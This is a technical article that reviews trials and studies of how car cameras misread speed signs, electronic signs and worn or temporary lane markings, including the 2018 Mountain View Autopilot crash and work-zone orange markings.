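Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, ran a separate trial for its *Implications of Traffic Sign Recognition (TSR) Systems for Road Operators* (2018). Its team drove a range of modern cars in Melbourne, Sydney and Auckland, and tested others, including pre-release models, on a closed track. The summary, *Traffic signs need changes to support automated vehicles* (2018), lists signs on side roads and off-ramps near motorways as a key issue but gives no error rates. Arup, the engineering firm that carried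 out the study, describes the error more precisely in *Austroads Connected and Autonomous Vehicles Traffic Sign Recognition Trials*, saying that cars registered the speed for a nearby exit ramp while staying on the motorway.

Some simple geometry explains why exits are so difficult. Suppose that traffic drives on the right and that a car is in the lane next to an exit. The exit begins 40 metres ahead and runs straight, at an angle θ to the motorway. Its speed sign stands 60 metres further on, 4 metres to the right of the exit's centre line. The sign's distance to the right of the car's own path is then

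y = 60 · tan θ + 4 metres.

The camera can also use the sign's shape. A round sign seen at an angle looks like an ellipse, with

width / height = cos α,

where α is the angle between the direction the sign faces and the line from the sign to the camera. The table assumes that the sign is 20 pixels high at this distance of 100 metres, as in the earlier example.

| Where the sign belongs | Distance to the right of the car's path | Width in the image |
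|---|---|---|
| The motorway itself | 4 m | 20 pixels |
| Exit at 3° | 7 m | 20 pixels |
| Exit at 10° | 15 m | 20 pixels |
| Exit at 30° | 39 m | 19.8 pixels |
| Side road at 90°, sign 15 m from the car's path | 15 m | 3 pixels |

The camera sees the side road's sign almost edge-on, so the sign's shape in the image identifies it. Shape does not help with any of the three exits, because a sign on a straight exit faces back towards the point where the exit leaves the motorway, and so towards every car approaching that point. Small angles also barely change the shape, because the width of the image depends on the cosine of the angle. Turning a sign by five degrees narrows its image by 0.4%, or less than a tenth of a pixel here.

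That leaves sideways distance, which works well at 30 degrees and badly at three, where only 3 metres separate the exit's sign from one for the motorway. A motorway bend with a radius of 1,500 metres shifts the road sideways by Z²/(2R), or 3.3 metres, over the same 100 metres. Software that mistakes such a bend for a straight road can therefore place the exit's sign right beside the car's lane. From the second lane, the motorway's sign is 7.5 metres away, further than the exit's sign is from the first lane, so no fixed distance limit works for both lanes. The software has to know where the lanes are, but lane markings can mislead it at an exit. In both of Transurban's trials, some cars' lane-keeping systems followed a solid line up an exit ramp.

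Waiting to see which road the car takes is of limited help at a gentle exit. If the roads split at three degrees, they are still only about 3 metres apart when the car passes the sign, and a lane change briefly turns the car by a similar angle. The car may also look up the limit for the wrong road on a map, because the roads are only 5 metres apart 100 metres beyond the split and ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres. The camera and map can therefore fail together at a gentle exit, although they would check each other well at a right-angled side road.

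Designers can also use evidence of where the driver intends to go. Kia warns that its system may not work properly when the driver often uses the turn signal in a lane beside an exit ramp, or does not follow the navigation system's route. This suggests that the software uses the turn signal and the planned route to predict whether the car will exit. Both are sensible clues, but a driver may signal right only to change lanes.

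### Numbers on vehicles and on other signs

In several European countries, trucks and coaches carry a round plate on the back showing their own top speed. That speed is correct for the vehicle carrying the plate, so a car that takes it as the road's speed limit makes a relevance error. Kia lists signs attached to other vehicles among its system's limitations, and Transurban found that cars in Sydney took signs on buses for the motorway's limit.

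A plate on a vehicle ahead can be recognised if it stays the same size in the image, as may have happened with the moving stop sign, but this clue disappears when the car is overtaking. Suppose a car at 120 km/h approaches a truck at 80 km/h, and the truck's plate is 20 centimetres wide and 20 metres ahead. The plate covers as many pixels as a 60-centimetre sign 60 metres ahead. The car closes on the plate at 40 km/h, a third of the speed at which it would approach the sign, but the plate is also three times nearer, so the two images grow at the same rate. Position may not help either, because a plate half a metre above the camera and 2.5 metres to its right looks like a sign 1.5 metres above the camera and 7.5 metres to the right, where a real sign might well stand. The software must detect that the number is on a truck, but rejecting every sign on a vehicle causes the problem already seen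 with school buses.

With other roadside numbers, the car reads the digits correctly but mistakes the type of sign. Kia's list includes minimum-speed signs, and numbers on street signs or other signs that the system takes for a limit, which could include route numbers. An American minimum-speed sign is a white rectangle with black figures, like the maximum-speed sign, and only the wording differs. Austroads found that cars mistook many advisory signs, such as those recommending a speed for a bend, for legal limits. Arup reports that the cars could not understand text such as "End Zone". A system that reads only digits would mistake a sign that ends a limit for one that starts it.

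European signs depend less on words, but they are not uniform. Unger and Schubert (2018), of the accident research institute VUFO, reviewed the evidence in *Qualitative assessment of Intelligent Speed Adaptation (ISA) systems*, a desk study for FIA Region I, a federation of motoring organisations. They note that the international convention on road signs requires speed limit signs to be round with a white or yellow background, but leaves countries some freedom in fonts and colours. An earlier project they cite found that countries mark the start of a limit fairly consistently, but the end less so. The sign for the end of a limit repeats the number in light grey with a diagonal band across it. If the camera misses the band, the car adopts the limit at the point where it stops applying.

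### Limits that depend on the time, the weather or the vehicle

Van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard (2025), in *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems*, distinguish explicit limits, which appear as a number on a sign, from conditional ones, which apply only in certain circumstances. For a conditional limit, the car must read the number and the condition, then check whether the condition holds. A clock is enough for a night-time limit, but a limit in the rain needs a rain sensor or something similar, and a limit for vehicles with trailers requires the car to detect that it is towing one.

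The cars in the Austroads trial seem to have failed at the second step. According to Arup, they read the speed limit in a school zone and adjusted to it at any time of day. Suppose that a zone is active for three hours on 200 days a year, or 600 of the year's 8,760 hours. A car that always applies the lower limit is then wrong 93% of the time, though on a smaller share of its trips, since people drive less at night. A car that always ignored the sign would be wrong much less often, but it would be far more dangerous.

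Transurban found that some cars misapplied a fixed sign showing the speed limit for when the electronic sign is switched off. They adopted that limit while the electronic sign was on. Transurban recommended reconsidering such signs, which would cost less than programming every car to interpret them correctly.

### Electronic signs

People see an LED sign as steadily lit, but many such signs switch their LEDs on and off too quickly for the eye to notice. A camera with a short exposure can take its picture while the LEDs are off. If the sign pulses f times a second and is lit for a share D of each cycle, the probability that an exposure of length T catches no light is

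1 − D − f · T,

or zero if that number is negative. With invented but plausible values of 100 pulses a second, 20% of each cycle lit and an exposure of one millisecond in bright sunshine, the camera misses the light in 70% of its frames. At dusk, with an exposure of 10 milliseconds, it misses none.

Taking more frames may not help. If the sign pulses 90 times a second and the camera takes exactly 30 frames a second, every frame falls at the same point in the cycle, so the sign can look dark in every frame. Some signs also light their sections in turn, so a short exposure captures only part of the number. An 8 without its left-hand strokes looks like a 3, so 80 would look like 30.

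*Guidance and Readability Criteria for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems Reading Electronic Signs* (Chidambara Raj, Sozio and van der Velden, 2020) reports that carmakers described flicker as a common problem, and that it appeared to have the greatest effect on whether cars could read electronic signs. Newer camera sensors can compensate for flicker, but in 2020 the industry had not agreed on how to measure it or how much compensation a car needs. Depending on its signs, a road agency may need anything from a software update to new hardware to fix the problem, at an estimated cost of one million to tens of millions of dollars.

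The only error figures from these trials come from iMOVE Australia's (2020) summary of the Brisbane trial, which says that cars misread or could not read electronic speed signs 65% of the time on open roads and 95% of the time in tunnels. These figures are averages over seven cars, so the 65% could mean that four or five cars could never read the signs and the others always could, or that every car failed on about two signs out of three. Transurban's own summary fits the first pattern better, because it says that the signs were harder for "some vehicles". It also reports that cars read flashing signs more reliably than continuous ones, so a visible flash evidently does not have the same effect as rapid flicker.

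These figures are eight years old and describe cars built before manufacturers widely adopted the newer sensors. But the Tesla in Thatcham's 2026 test still had trouble with LED signs, and Austroads (2023) still included electronic signs in its review of what road agencies could change to support automated vehicles.

### Limits without a number, and old maps

Speed limits often apply without a posted number. A town-entry sign can set a limit by marking the start of a built-up area, and a driver who turns into an unsigned street is expected to know the general rule. Unger and Schubert found that the location, not a speed sign, set the limit in 44% of the German accidents they examined. ACEA, the European carmakers' association, acknowledged that a camera alone cannot handle all such cases. A camera may recognise a town's name on a sign, but a map already records where the town begins.

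Maps also cause errors. In Sydney and Brisbane, cars sometimes announced a new limit where there was no sign, apparently because their map contained one. If a share c of limits changes each year and a car's map is t years old, roughly c · t of its limits are out of date. At an assumed 2% a year, a five-year-old map would be wrong about one limit in ten, and probably more often around new roads and building sites, where authorities change limits most.

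Frequent updates reduce this error, but they depend on the authorities reporting their changes. Van der Laan and colleagues describe an EU regulation, applicable from 1 January 2025, that requires speed-limit data to be available through national access points. Updates also need a connection, and Kia lists an unstable link to the map server among the conditions that can disrupt its system.

ISA now typically uses cameras and maps together, according to van der Laan and colleagues, who draw on work that the British research organisation TRL did for the European Commission. Unger and Schubert found 16 cars with ISA in Euro NCAP's ratings from 2017 and 2018. Only two used both sources, while 13 used only a camera and one used only a map.

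Combining camera and map data makes errors harder to explain. On public roads, Austroads could not easily tell what the camera had contributed to the displayed limit, so it recorded the camera's output separately on a test track. A tester who sees only the dashboard likewise cannot easily tell whether a wrong limit of 60 displayed beside an exit came from the exit's sign or from the map entry for the exit road.

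### Errors of reading and errors of relevance

Unger and Schubert collected accuracy figures from earlier studies of sign recognition.

| Conditions | Signs recognised correctly |
|---|---|
| Simulations and best cases | 90–98% |
| Real roads | 75–97% |
| Night | 83–89% |
| Rain | 75% |

They put the average error rate at about 10% in normal, dry conditions and assumed 15–25% in rain or at night. The higher range is weakly supported because the rain figure comes from one source and the night figure from two. A 2018 test by the German automobile club ADAC also found an error rate of about 10%, in five cars that all used both a camera and a map. Eight years later, Thatcham's three cars failed at 10% to 26% of speed-limit changes. The tests differ too much to show that the technology has become worse, but they don't suggest a large improvement.

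None of these figures separates reading errors from relevance errors. The closest thing to a breakdown is carmakers' 2015 ranking of what prevents cameras from recognising conventional signs. They put graffiti and vandalism, poor sign position and obstructions such as foliage at the top, confusion with signs on adjacent roads in the next group, and lighting near the bottom. This is informed opinion, but the carmakers were advising road authorities on what to improve, so they had reason to emphasise faults the authorities could repair. The high rank of vandalism is also relevant to trials in which researchers deliberately altered speed signs.

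The Australian trials suggest a different order for motorways. In almost all the errors Transurban lists for fixed signs, the car applied a real number to the wrong road, vehicle or circumstances. With electronic signs, the cars had trouble reading the number at all. Lazar and colleagues' results support the finding for fixed signs, since deciding whether a sign was relevant caused more errors than detecting it. Relevance errors are therefore probably more common where fixed signs are clean and visibility is good, and reading errors where signs are electronic, dirty or wet. Which type is more common overall depends on how often drivers meet each set of conditions, and there appears to be no published count for production cars that would settle it.

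## Measurements of worn lane markings: when cameras lose the line

Lane markings are often hard for cameras to detect because traffic, weather and snowploughs wear them away. Engineers can measure that wear, and several teams have compared the measurements with what cameras detect.

### What the camera needs

By day, a camera finds a line because it is lighter than the road around it. At night, the line has to send headlight light back to the car. Manufacturers therefore embed glass or ceramic beads in the surface, which return part of the light towards its source. The measure of this retroreflectivity is

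R_L = L / E,

where L is the brightness (luminance) of the line from the driver's position, in millicandelas per square metre, and E is the headlight light reaching it, in lux. The unit is therefore mcd/m²/lx. If one lux falls on a line with an R_L of 150, the line's luminance is 150 mcd/m². A second coefficient, Qd, has the same unit but describes how bright the line looks in diffuse daylight.

The contrast ratio compares the line with the road:

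C = L_line / L_road.

Some researchers instead use Weber contrast, (L_line − L_road) / L_road, which is the contrast ratio minus one. A line three times as bright as the road has a contrast ratio of 3 but a Weber contrast of 2.

A line's width determines how many pixels wide it appears in the image. With a focal length of about 2,050 pixels, as in one research camera described below, a 4-inch (10-centimetre) line 30 metres ahead is about 7 pixels wide and a 6-inch line about 10. At 60 metres these widths halve. A broken line also gives the camera less paint to detect. With 10-foot dashes and 30-foot gaps, only a quarter of the line's length is painted, and if one dash wears away, the gap grows to 70 feet (21 metres).

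### How contrast falls with wear

Suppose that paint comes off in flecks too small for the camera to resolve, so that each pixel averages paint and bare road. If a share p of the paint is left and the new line had a contrast ratio of C₀, the ratio becomes

C = 1 + p · (C₀ − 1).

In this table, the assumed R_L is 300 for a new line and 15 for the road, and the assumed Qd is 160 for the line and 80 for the road.

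| Paint left | Contrast ratio at night | Contrast ratio by day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 2 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 5.8 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.1 |

The line starts with far more contrast at night than by day, but the values in the night column hold only if the remaining paint keeps all its beads. If that paint has also lost two-thirds of its retroreflectivity, the night ratio with a quarter of the paint left is only 2.4.

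Real lines show a similar difference between day and night. For *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques* (2025), Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues examined nine 100-metre stretches of a German motorway. Most of the team were from RWTH Aachen University, and one member was from M. Swarovski, which makes beads for road markings. They drove a test car along each stretch on a dry road by day and by night, on a moist road by day, and in light rain at night. Three of the solid lines were white tape that traffic had worn down. The most reflective had an R_L of 531 and the least reflective 111, which is 79% lower. On a dry night the duller tape had 55% less Weber contrast in the camera image (3.8 instead of 8.3), but by day it had only 6% less.

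### A useful measure by night, a poor one by day

The Aachen researchers measured how strongly the line stood out in the camera image, rather than whether a particular car detected the line. This contrast shows how much margin any detection software would have. For white lines at night, R_L accounted for 76% to 91% of the variation in contrast, depending on the type of line and whether the road was wet.

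Daytime visibility (Qd) was not a useful predictor. Among the flat lines, the three with the highest Qd contrast had the lowest contrast in the camera image. However, those three were all dashed, 15 centimetres wide and on the left of the lane, while the other three were solid, 30 centimetres wide and on the right. The comparison may therefore reflect the kind of line or its position more than its brightness. The study included only six flat lines and eight textured ones, too few to separate these effects.

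A Norwegian experiment supports the finding that detection differs between night and day. For *Using ADAS to Future-Proof Roads*, Storsæter, Pitera and McCormack (2021) drove a 2018-model car with lane departure warning for more than 200 km and compared its detection of the right-hand edge line with readings from an onboard retroreflectivity instrument. In 92% to 98% of cases, their statistical model correctly predicted whether the car would detect the line. The highest figure came from county roads at night, where the car found the line much less often, so a model that usually predicted failure would also have scored well.

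Storsæter and colleagues concluded that retroreflectivity (R_L) had very little effect, because its odds ratio was close to 1. But that ratio describes the effect of a one-unit change, and R_L varies by hundreds of units. An odds ratio of 1.01 multiplies the odds of detection by 2.7 over a difference of 100 units. Their test of possible thresholds also suggests that retroreflectivity matters at night, when both it and contrast helped to predict detection. Neither helped by day. On one stretch of county road, which they drove on consecutive days in the same weather, the car detected the line many times in daylight and never in the dark.

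### Rain and low sun

Water can cover the beads on a flat line and reflect headlights away from the car like a mirror. Textured lines have raised lumps that stand above a thin film of water. In the Aachen tests, rain reduced the average night-time Weber contrast of flat white lines from 5.0 to 1.2, but textured white lines only fell from 4.9 to 4.0.

Rain also adds false edges, such as the reflection of a traffic sign on the wet road. To allow for these, Biermeier and colleagues calculated an edge score,

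S = T₈₀ / T₉₉,

where T₈₀ is the edge strength above which 80% of the line's own edge pixels lie, and T₉₉ is the threshold needed to reject 99% of the other edges. If S is above 1, a single threshold can do both. On a dry night all 14 white lines scored above 8. In the rain the eight textured lines still scored above 1, but four of the six flat ones fell below it. One of those four had an R_L of 374, the second highest of all the lines. Engineers normally measure R_L on a dry road, so a line can pass a strict inspection and still be hard to find in light rain.

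Storsæter and colleagues also summarise an older Swedish test, in which Lundkvist and Fors (2010) recorded how often a Volvo S80 detected the markings.

| Road and conditions | Markings detected |
|---|---|
| Main roads by day, wet or dry | About 99% |
| Main roads on a dry night | About 99% |
| Main roads on a wet night | 92% |
| Secondary roads by day | 80% |
| Sun low on the horizon | As low as 50% |

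Lundkvist and Fors attributed the result on secondary roads to worn or dirty lines. Detection was very low on some of these roads on wet nights. The figure for low sun shows that fresh paint does not always make a line detectable, since repainting does not reduce glare in the lens.

Wet roads were a particular problem by day in the main American experiment, Project 20-102(06) of the National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP), which state transport departments fund. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute ran it with an instrumented vehicle, according to Roads & Bridges' *A clear line of sight*. *Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut* (Shaon, Orlova and Jackson, 2024) describes tests of white and yellow lines of varying retroreflectivity in eight combinations of light and moisture. Two aftermarket devices from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance cameras,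 gave each line a confidence rating. The researchers concluded that a line needed enough contrast with the adjacent road to get consistently high ratings.

The same team then compared 4-inch and 6-inch lines for the American Traffic Safety Services Association, a trade body. The wider tape consistently improved detection on wet roads by day, and the results suggested that its advantage grew with speed. A wet road can reflect the bright sky towards the camera and become almost as light as the line. A wider line gives the software more pixels to detect, though it doesn't restore the lost contrast.

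### How worn a line can be before a car misses it

On a dry test track, researchers made lines ranging from very good to extremely worn and tested a machine-vision system on them by day and night. The system detected every line. Cameras can evidently find lines that a road authority would consider overdue for repainting, at least when the road is dry and few other edges could be mistaken for lines.

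Formosa, Quddus and colleagues did find a limit in another controlled experiment. They changed the appearance of lane markings at a closed motorway facility and tested a car's own lane departure warning system. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), the system was accurate more than 95% of the time when the lines had faded by 50%, but only about 54% of the time when they had faded by 75%. If fading means loss of paint, the worked example gives daytime contrast ratios of 1.5 and 1.25 for these two lines. A small drop in contrast may therefore make a reliable system fail about half the time.

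A study in Connecticut looked for such a limit on public roads. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, drove eight production cars from different makers before, during and after the lines were repainted, by day and by night. Researchers from the University of Connecticut measured the lines with a separate vehicle, then watched video of the cars' dashboards to see when each car displayed a line as detected. Because of poor video, positioning errors and changes in the construction schedule, only five of the eight cars could be compared.

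Shaon and colleagues found no apparent relationship between whether the cars detected a line and its retroreflectivity, width, colour or contrast. The cars tended to detect lines with an R_L of only 50 to 100, and reliably detected lines 3 inches wide. These findings are compatible with the Aachen results, because a line can lose half its contrast in the camera image and still be easy enough to detect that the dashboard symbol doesn't change. The problems with the data may also partly explain why the study found no relationship.

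The failures the Connecticut team did identify had more to do with road layout than with the age of the paint. Cars lost the line where it changed from yellow to white or from solid to dashed, where the lane was unusually wide, and where an object lay on the marking. In one case a car took three seconds to detect the line again, which at 45 mph is 60 metres of road. Cars also falsely detected pavement joints and raised kerbs as lane lines.

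### Why the thresholds disagree

Researchers have proposed different minimum contrasts for detection at night, partly because they calculate contrast differently. Lundkvist and Fors gave a minimum Weber contrast of 3 for their Volvo, while Storsæter and colleagues found minimum contrast ratios of 2.74 on a motorway and 8 on county roads.

| Test | Published threshold | As a contrast ratio |
|---|---|---|
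| Lundkvist and Fors | 3 | 4 |
| Storsæter and colleagues, motorway | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Storsæter and colleagues, county roads | 8 | 8 |

Converting the figures to a common definition still leaves a threefold difference between the two kinds of road within a single study, where the car and instrument were the same. The two teams used different instruments, so even the converted figures are only roughly comparable.

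The Norwegian county roads had thinner markings than the motorway, and the car sometimes slowed there for bends and roundabouts. A threshold calculated from such data reflects all those differences. It is the contrast that best separated hits from misses on a particular set of roads, and a line with slightly higher contrast on another road may still be too faint.

A line's contrast depends on the pavement as much as the paint. A line with an R_L of 50 has a contrast ratio of 5 on pavement with an R_L of 10, but only 2 on pavement with an R_L of 25. The problem is greater by day, because the brightness of the road varies more. The Aachen team found large changes in the pavement's Qd but only slight ones in its R_L. A dark asphalt patch produced false edges in daylight but was invisible to the camera at night, so the same stretch of road can need different thresholds by day and at night.

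The studies also used different cameras and definitions of success. The NCHRP team recorded confidence ratings, the Connecticut team a symbol on the dashboard and the Aachen team the strength of edges. Manufacturers do not disclose which features of the image their software uses, so outsiders cannot convert between these measures. Marr and colleagues' 2020 work for Austroads included wet roads and glare on a closed track. Biermeier and colleagues cite it to support their view that the field needs to understand in more detail what makes a line detectable.

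No single value of R_L can therefore guarantee detection. A minimum is still a sensible maintenance rule, because brighter lines give a camera more margin on a dry night and also help human drivers. But a car can miss a line above the minimum without being defective, and detecting a line below it does not show that the car will detect that line in rain.

### Lost lines per mile

Data from lane-keeping systems come closest to measuring how often, per mile, a car loses the markings in ordinary driving, which experiments on selected lines do not capture. *Prioritizing Roadway Pavement Marking Maintenance Using Lane Keep Assist Sensor Data* (Mahlberg, Sakhare and colleagues, 2021), by a team from Purdue University and Ford, proposed using such data to decide which roads to repaint first. The team recorded whether a test vehicle on Indiana's interstate highways detected the left line, the right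 line, both or neither. They excluded driving below 40 mph, when the system was inactive, and moments when the driver was signalling.

The vehicle detected both lines on 80.2% of the 2,652 miles in 2020 and on 92.3% in 2021. In Mahlberg and colleagues' breakdown by highway district, the district with the lowest detection rate changed most.

| District | Both lines detected, 2020 | Both lines detected, 2021 |
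|---|---|---|
| Seymour | 73.7% | 94.2% |
| La Porte | 75.2% | 92.6% |
| Greenfield | 75.9% | 90.3% |
| Crawfordsville | 84.9% | 89.8% |
| Fort Wayne | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| Vincennes | 88.4% | 96.3% |

Repainting could explain much of the improvement, but differences in weather or light could also have contributed. Even in the better year, the system missed at least one line on 7.7% of the network, or about 204 miles. That averages 77 metres in every kilometre. As with speed limits, the number of errors depends on the length of each one. If a typical gap in detection lasted 50 metres, the vehicle would lose a line about 1.5 times per kilometre. If it lasted 500 metres, this would happen once every 6.5 kilometres.

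These losses happen much more often than dangerous steering errors. A system that loses one line may follow the other, and one that loses both can hand the steering back to the driver. Some of the losses may also not be false negatives, because there was no line to detect, for example where an exit interrupts the edge line.

A more serious gap is that the data record whether the system detected two lines, but not whether they were the right two. A car following a pavement joint, or the wrong line at an exit, could count as a success. Such data therefore work well for finding worn stretches of road, but poorly for finding places where a car would steer out of its lane while still detecting two lines.

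### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot left its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and struck the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), is probably the most detailed public account of a lane-keeping error.

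The Tesla was in the second lane from the left, beside an exit lane. The solid line between the two lanes split ahead to enclose a gore, the triangle of pavement between diverging roads that traffic is not supposed to use. The gore was 630 feet (190 metres) long and widened to 17.5 feet at the barrier. Its right-hand line, which also marked the left edge of the Tesla's lane, had faded over the first half of its length. The left-hand line was more visible.

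| Time before impact | Distance to the barrier's crash cushion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 seconds | 560 feet | Autopilot began steering left, with no hands detected on the wheel |
| 3.9 seconds | 375 feet | The car was inside the gore, no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began to accelerate from 62 mph |
| 0 seconds | 0 feet | The car hit the cushion at 70.8 mph, without a collision warning or any braking |

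Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost its prediction of the lane line, had identified a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. The NTSB could not establish the exact reason. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* reports that NTSB staff, at a public session on the findings, said the likely explanation was a combination of faded lines, bright sun and the vehicle ahead.

The geometry makes the engineers' explanation plausible. If the gore widened evenly, it was about 7 feet wide where the car was centred in it, just enough for a Model X. Further on, it reached the width of an ordinary lane. If the software mistook the gore's left-hand line for the edge of its own lane, it would have detected a second line on the right where the paint was less worn, and the two would have looked like a lane leading straight to the barrier. In that case, the car detected a false lane,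 which was worse than only losing a line because nothing prompted it to warn the driver.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention the faded line. The Board attributed the crash to Autopilot steering the car into the gore "due to system limitations", and to the driver not responding because he was distracted, likely by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. At the time, Autopilot could allow three minutes without hands on the wheel before its first warning.

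Another car had damaged the crash cushion 11 days earlier, and the highway patrol had not reported the damage. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired the cushion in time.

The Board also found that the lack of optional diagonal stripes or chevrons inside the gore probably did not contribute to the crash. Tesla had told investigators that such stripes would not have changed the behaviour of the software then in the car. The Board's finding does not extend to the other road markings.

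The same car had probably made the same error before. In 15 days of data from the preceding month, investigators identified two mornings on which Autopilot steered left, apparently near this gore. Both times the driver had his hands on the wheel and corrected the car within two seconds. After the second occasion, four days before the crash, he wrote to a friend that Autopilot had almost led him into the median again. Two errors in 15 passes would be a rate of 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 40%, but the data did not include the car's position, so even the count is uncertain. Still, like the repeated FSD failures at the intersection in Joppa, these events suggest that errors can cluster at a single location.

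Tesla later changed how its software identified lanes and, in June 2018, added an immediate warning if it detected unusual lane lines while the driver's hands were off the wheel. The NTSB did not know whether these changes would have prevented the crash. The case is more than eight years old, so it is weak evidence of how often current software fails, but it shows that a natural misreading of lane markings can contribute to a death. Researchers have since tried to cause the same kind of error with stickers on the road.

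### What road authorities have changed

California repainted the lines after the crash and added chevrons to the gore in July 2018. In 2020 the Federal Highway Administration proposed chevrons in exit gores nationally, as part of a draft revision of the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the US standard for signs, signals and markings. According to Shaon and colleagues, the draft also proposed

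- lines at least 6 inches wide on freeways, expressways and ramps, and on other roads with limits above 40 mph;
- dotted extensions of the edge line past entrances and exits, where a camera would otherwise meet a gap;
- dark borders or similar contrast markings on light pavement;
- dashes at least 10 feet long, with gaps of no more than 30 feet.

The final edition, dated December 2023 and in force since 18 January 2024, has a looser width standard. Shaon and colleagues report that it calls for 4 to 6 inches on most public roads, which allows many 4-inch lines to remain. They also report that it requires an R_L of at least 50 in dry conditions where the speed limit is 35 mph or more. An earlier American proposal would have required 100 where the limit exceeds 70 mph.

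The European Road Assessment Programme suggested a stricter minimum of 150 on dry roads, which several countries already required. At the time of the Norwegian test, Norway required 150, or 100 on roads with fewer than 5,000 vehicles a day. The Aachen results suggest that even the American minimum can be enough for a camera on a dry night. Two lines with an R_L of about 40 still had edge scores above 8 in those conditions, but both scored below 1 in the rain.

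Road agencies also have to weigh spending on wider and brighter lines against other repairs. Connecticut's transport department commissioned its study partly to check whether the draft's requirements were worth the cost. The department supports improvements that help both cameras and human drivers, but does not want driver assistance to depend on the department's ability to keep every road in pristine condition.

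## Temporary and construction-zone markings: two sets of lines on one road

In construction zones, crews often paint new lane lines while the old ones are still partly visible. The road can then have two sets of lines that lead to different places, and a camera may detect both.

### What changes in a construction zone

Crews keep traffic moving past roadworks by shifting the lanes sideways, narrowing them or diverting them onto the opposite carriageway. They grind off the old lines or cover them with black tape, but traces often remain. Williamson and Lin (2023), in *Effectiveness of Contrast Markings on Roadways and Orange Markings in Work Zones*, explain that some paint may survive the grinding, or the freshly ground strip may differ in colour from the surrounding pavement. Road engineers call both kinds of trace *ghost markings*. They can be quite conspicuous in certain light, according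 to Shaw, Chitturi and Noyce in *Special-Color Pavement Marking for Highway Work Zones*. A lane-detection system that reports one as a lane line produces a false positive.

Bad weather can also hide the valid lines. *Orange Work Zone Pavement Markings*, by DeDene and Dupont, describes the reconstruction of the Zoo Interchange near Milwaukee, where ghost markings were a persistent problem. In the winter of 2013–14, salt residue and snow obscured the lane lines and made the lane shifts particularly dangerous.

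Some places use colour to show which lines drivers should follow. Shaw and colleagues report that Ontario and several European countries mark temporary lanes in orange or yellow. In Germany, yellow lines legally override white ones. The United States already uses yellow lines to separate opposing traffic, so several states have tried orange instead, which was still experimental under federal rules in 2023.

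Cones and drums can also replace or override painted lines. A person understands that a row of cones across a lane closes it, even if the paint continues straight ahead. Software has to recognise each cone, join the cones into a boundary and give that boundary priority over the paint.

A map made before the roadwork began does not help, because it shows the lanes in their old positions, which match the ghost markings.

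### Tests of orange lines

Williamson and Lin's study for Indiana's transport department is one of the few to test how cars, as well as drivers, respond to orange lines. They drove cars with Level 1 and Level 2 systems at 55 to 70 mph and watched how the lane departure warning or lane keeping responded. They tested each kind of marking at least 50 times, but their account of the test doesn't include the number of cars.

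| Marking | Detected |
|---|---|
| White or yellow line | 100% |
| Orange line, solid or dashed | 100% |
| Ghost marking | 0% |

On worn stretches of dashed white line, the systems warned late, when the car was already 6 to 12 inches over the line. They ignored ghost markings even where some paint remained in the groove.

With zero detections in 50 trials, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 6% (a one-sided 95% limit, assuming independent trials). The limit would be higher if the team used only two or three models or drove over the same few ghost markings repeatedly, because the trials would then not be independent.

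The position of the ghost markings matters more. Most were in the middle of the lane or crossed it diagonally, and Williamson and Lin caution that one close beside the new line might have a different effect. Lane-keeping software looks for lines that follow the road about a lane's width apart. It can reject a diagonal trace because of its direction, and a mid-lane trace because it would make the lane half its proper width. Neither check works on an old lane line that runs parallel and close to the new one. The test also does not show what a system does when the ghost marking is the clearest line in view.

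The 100% figure for orange lines shows only that the systems detected them, and a system can detect an orange line without giving it priority over a white one. Some systems may not distinguish the colours at all, since Williamson and Lin note that working in greyscale can reduce the cost. Suppose that in a greyscale daytime image a new white line has a contrast ratio of 2.5 and a new orange line 1.6 (both invented). By the wear formula in the previous section, an old white line would match the orange one if it still had

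p = (1.6 − 1) / (2.5 − 1) = 40%

of its paint. Grinding normally removes more than that, but crews sometimes leave the old line in place.

Orange lines also fade quickly. At one of the Indiana sites, in Lebanon, the orange paint had an average retroreflectivity (R_L) of 249 when new, 241 after 21 days and 98 after 77 days. Williamson and Lin estimated that it would fall to 50 after 103 days.

California has studied orange lines for longer. In its 2020 request to try them, Caltrans, the state's transport department, argued that they could reduce the confusion caused by ghost lines and removal scars, and suggested they might also help automated vehicles. The American Traffic Safety Services Association (ATSSA, 2023) raised the same possibility in its review of state trials.

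Caltrans's project did not test that idea. For *Orange Contrasted Temporary Pavement Delineation in Construction Zones* (2025), Linke, White and colleagues collected data on drivers and traffic incidents over three years on Interstate 5. In two surveys, with 1,185 and 531 responses, drivers clearly preferred the orange lines. Average speeds fell slightly in one stage of the construction, and lane keeping did not seem to suffer. The team filmed traffic from above to measure how far each vehicle was from the centre of its lane, and one ten-minute video covered 1,604 vehicles. The team also recorded dashboard videos to document how visible the lines were, but did not test driver-assistance systems.

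The California design probably has an advantage for cameras. Crews put orange beside the white line in one direction and just before each white stripe in the other, so a system that ignores colour should still detect the white paint.

The evidence that orange lines change how people drive is mixed. In Lebanon, where the limit was 55 mph, average speeds were 59 mph with orange lines and 63 mph in the opposite direction with ordinary ones. But *Orange Work Zone Pavement Marking Midwest Field Test* (2018), a comparison of two bridge projects in Wisconsin, found very similar behaviour with both colours. Williamson and Lin also calculated a 74% reduction in lane departure crashes, but they used only two short sites and warn that further studies may give different results.

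### Tests of removed lines and cones

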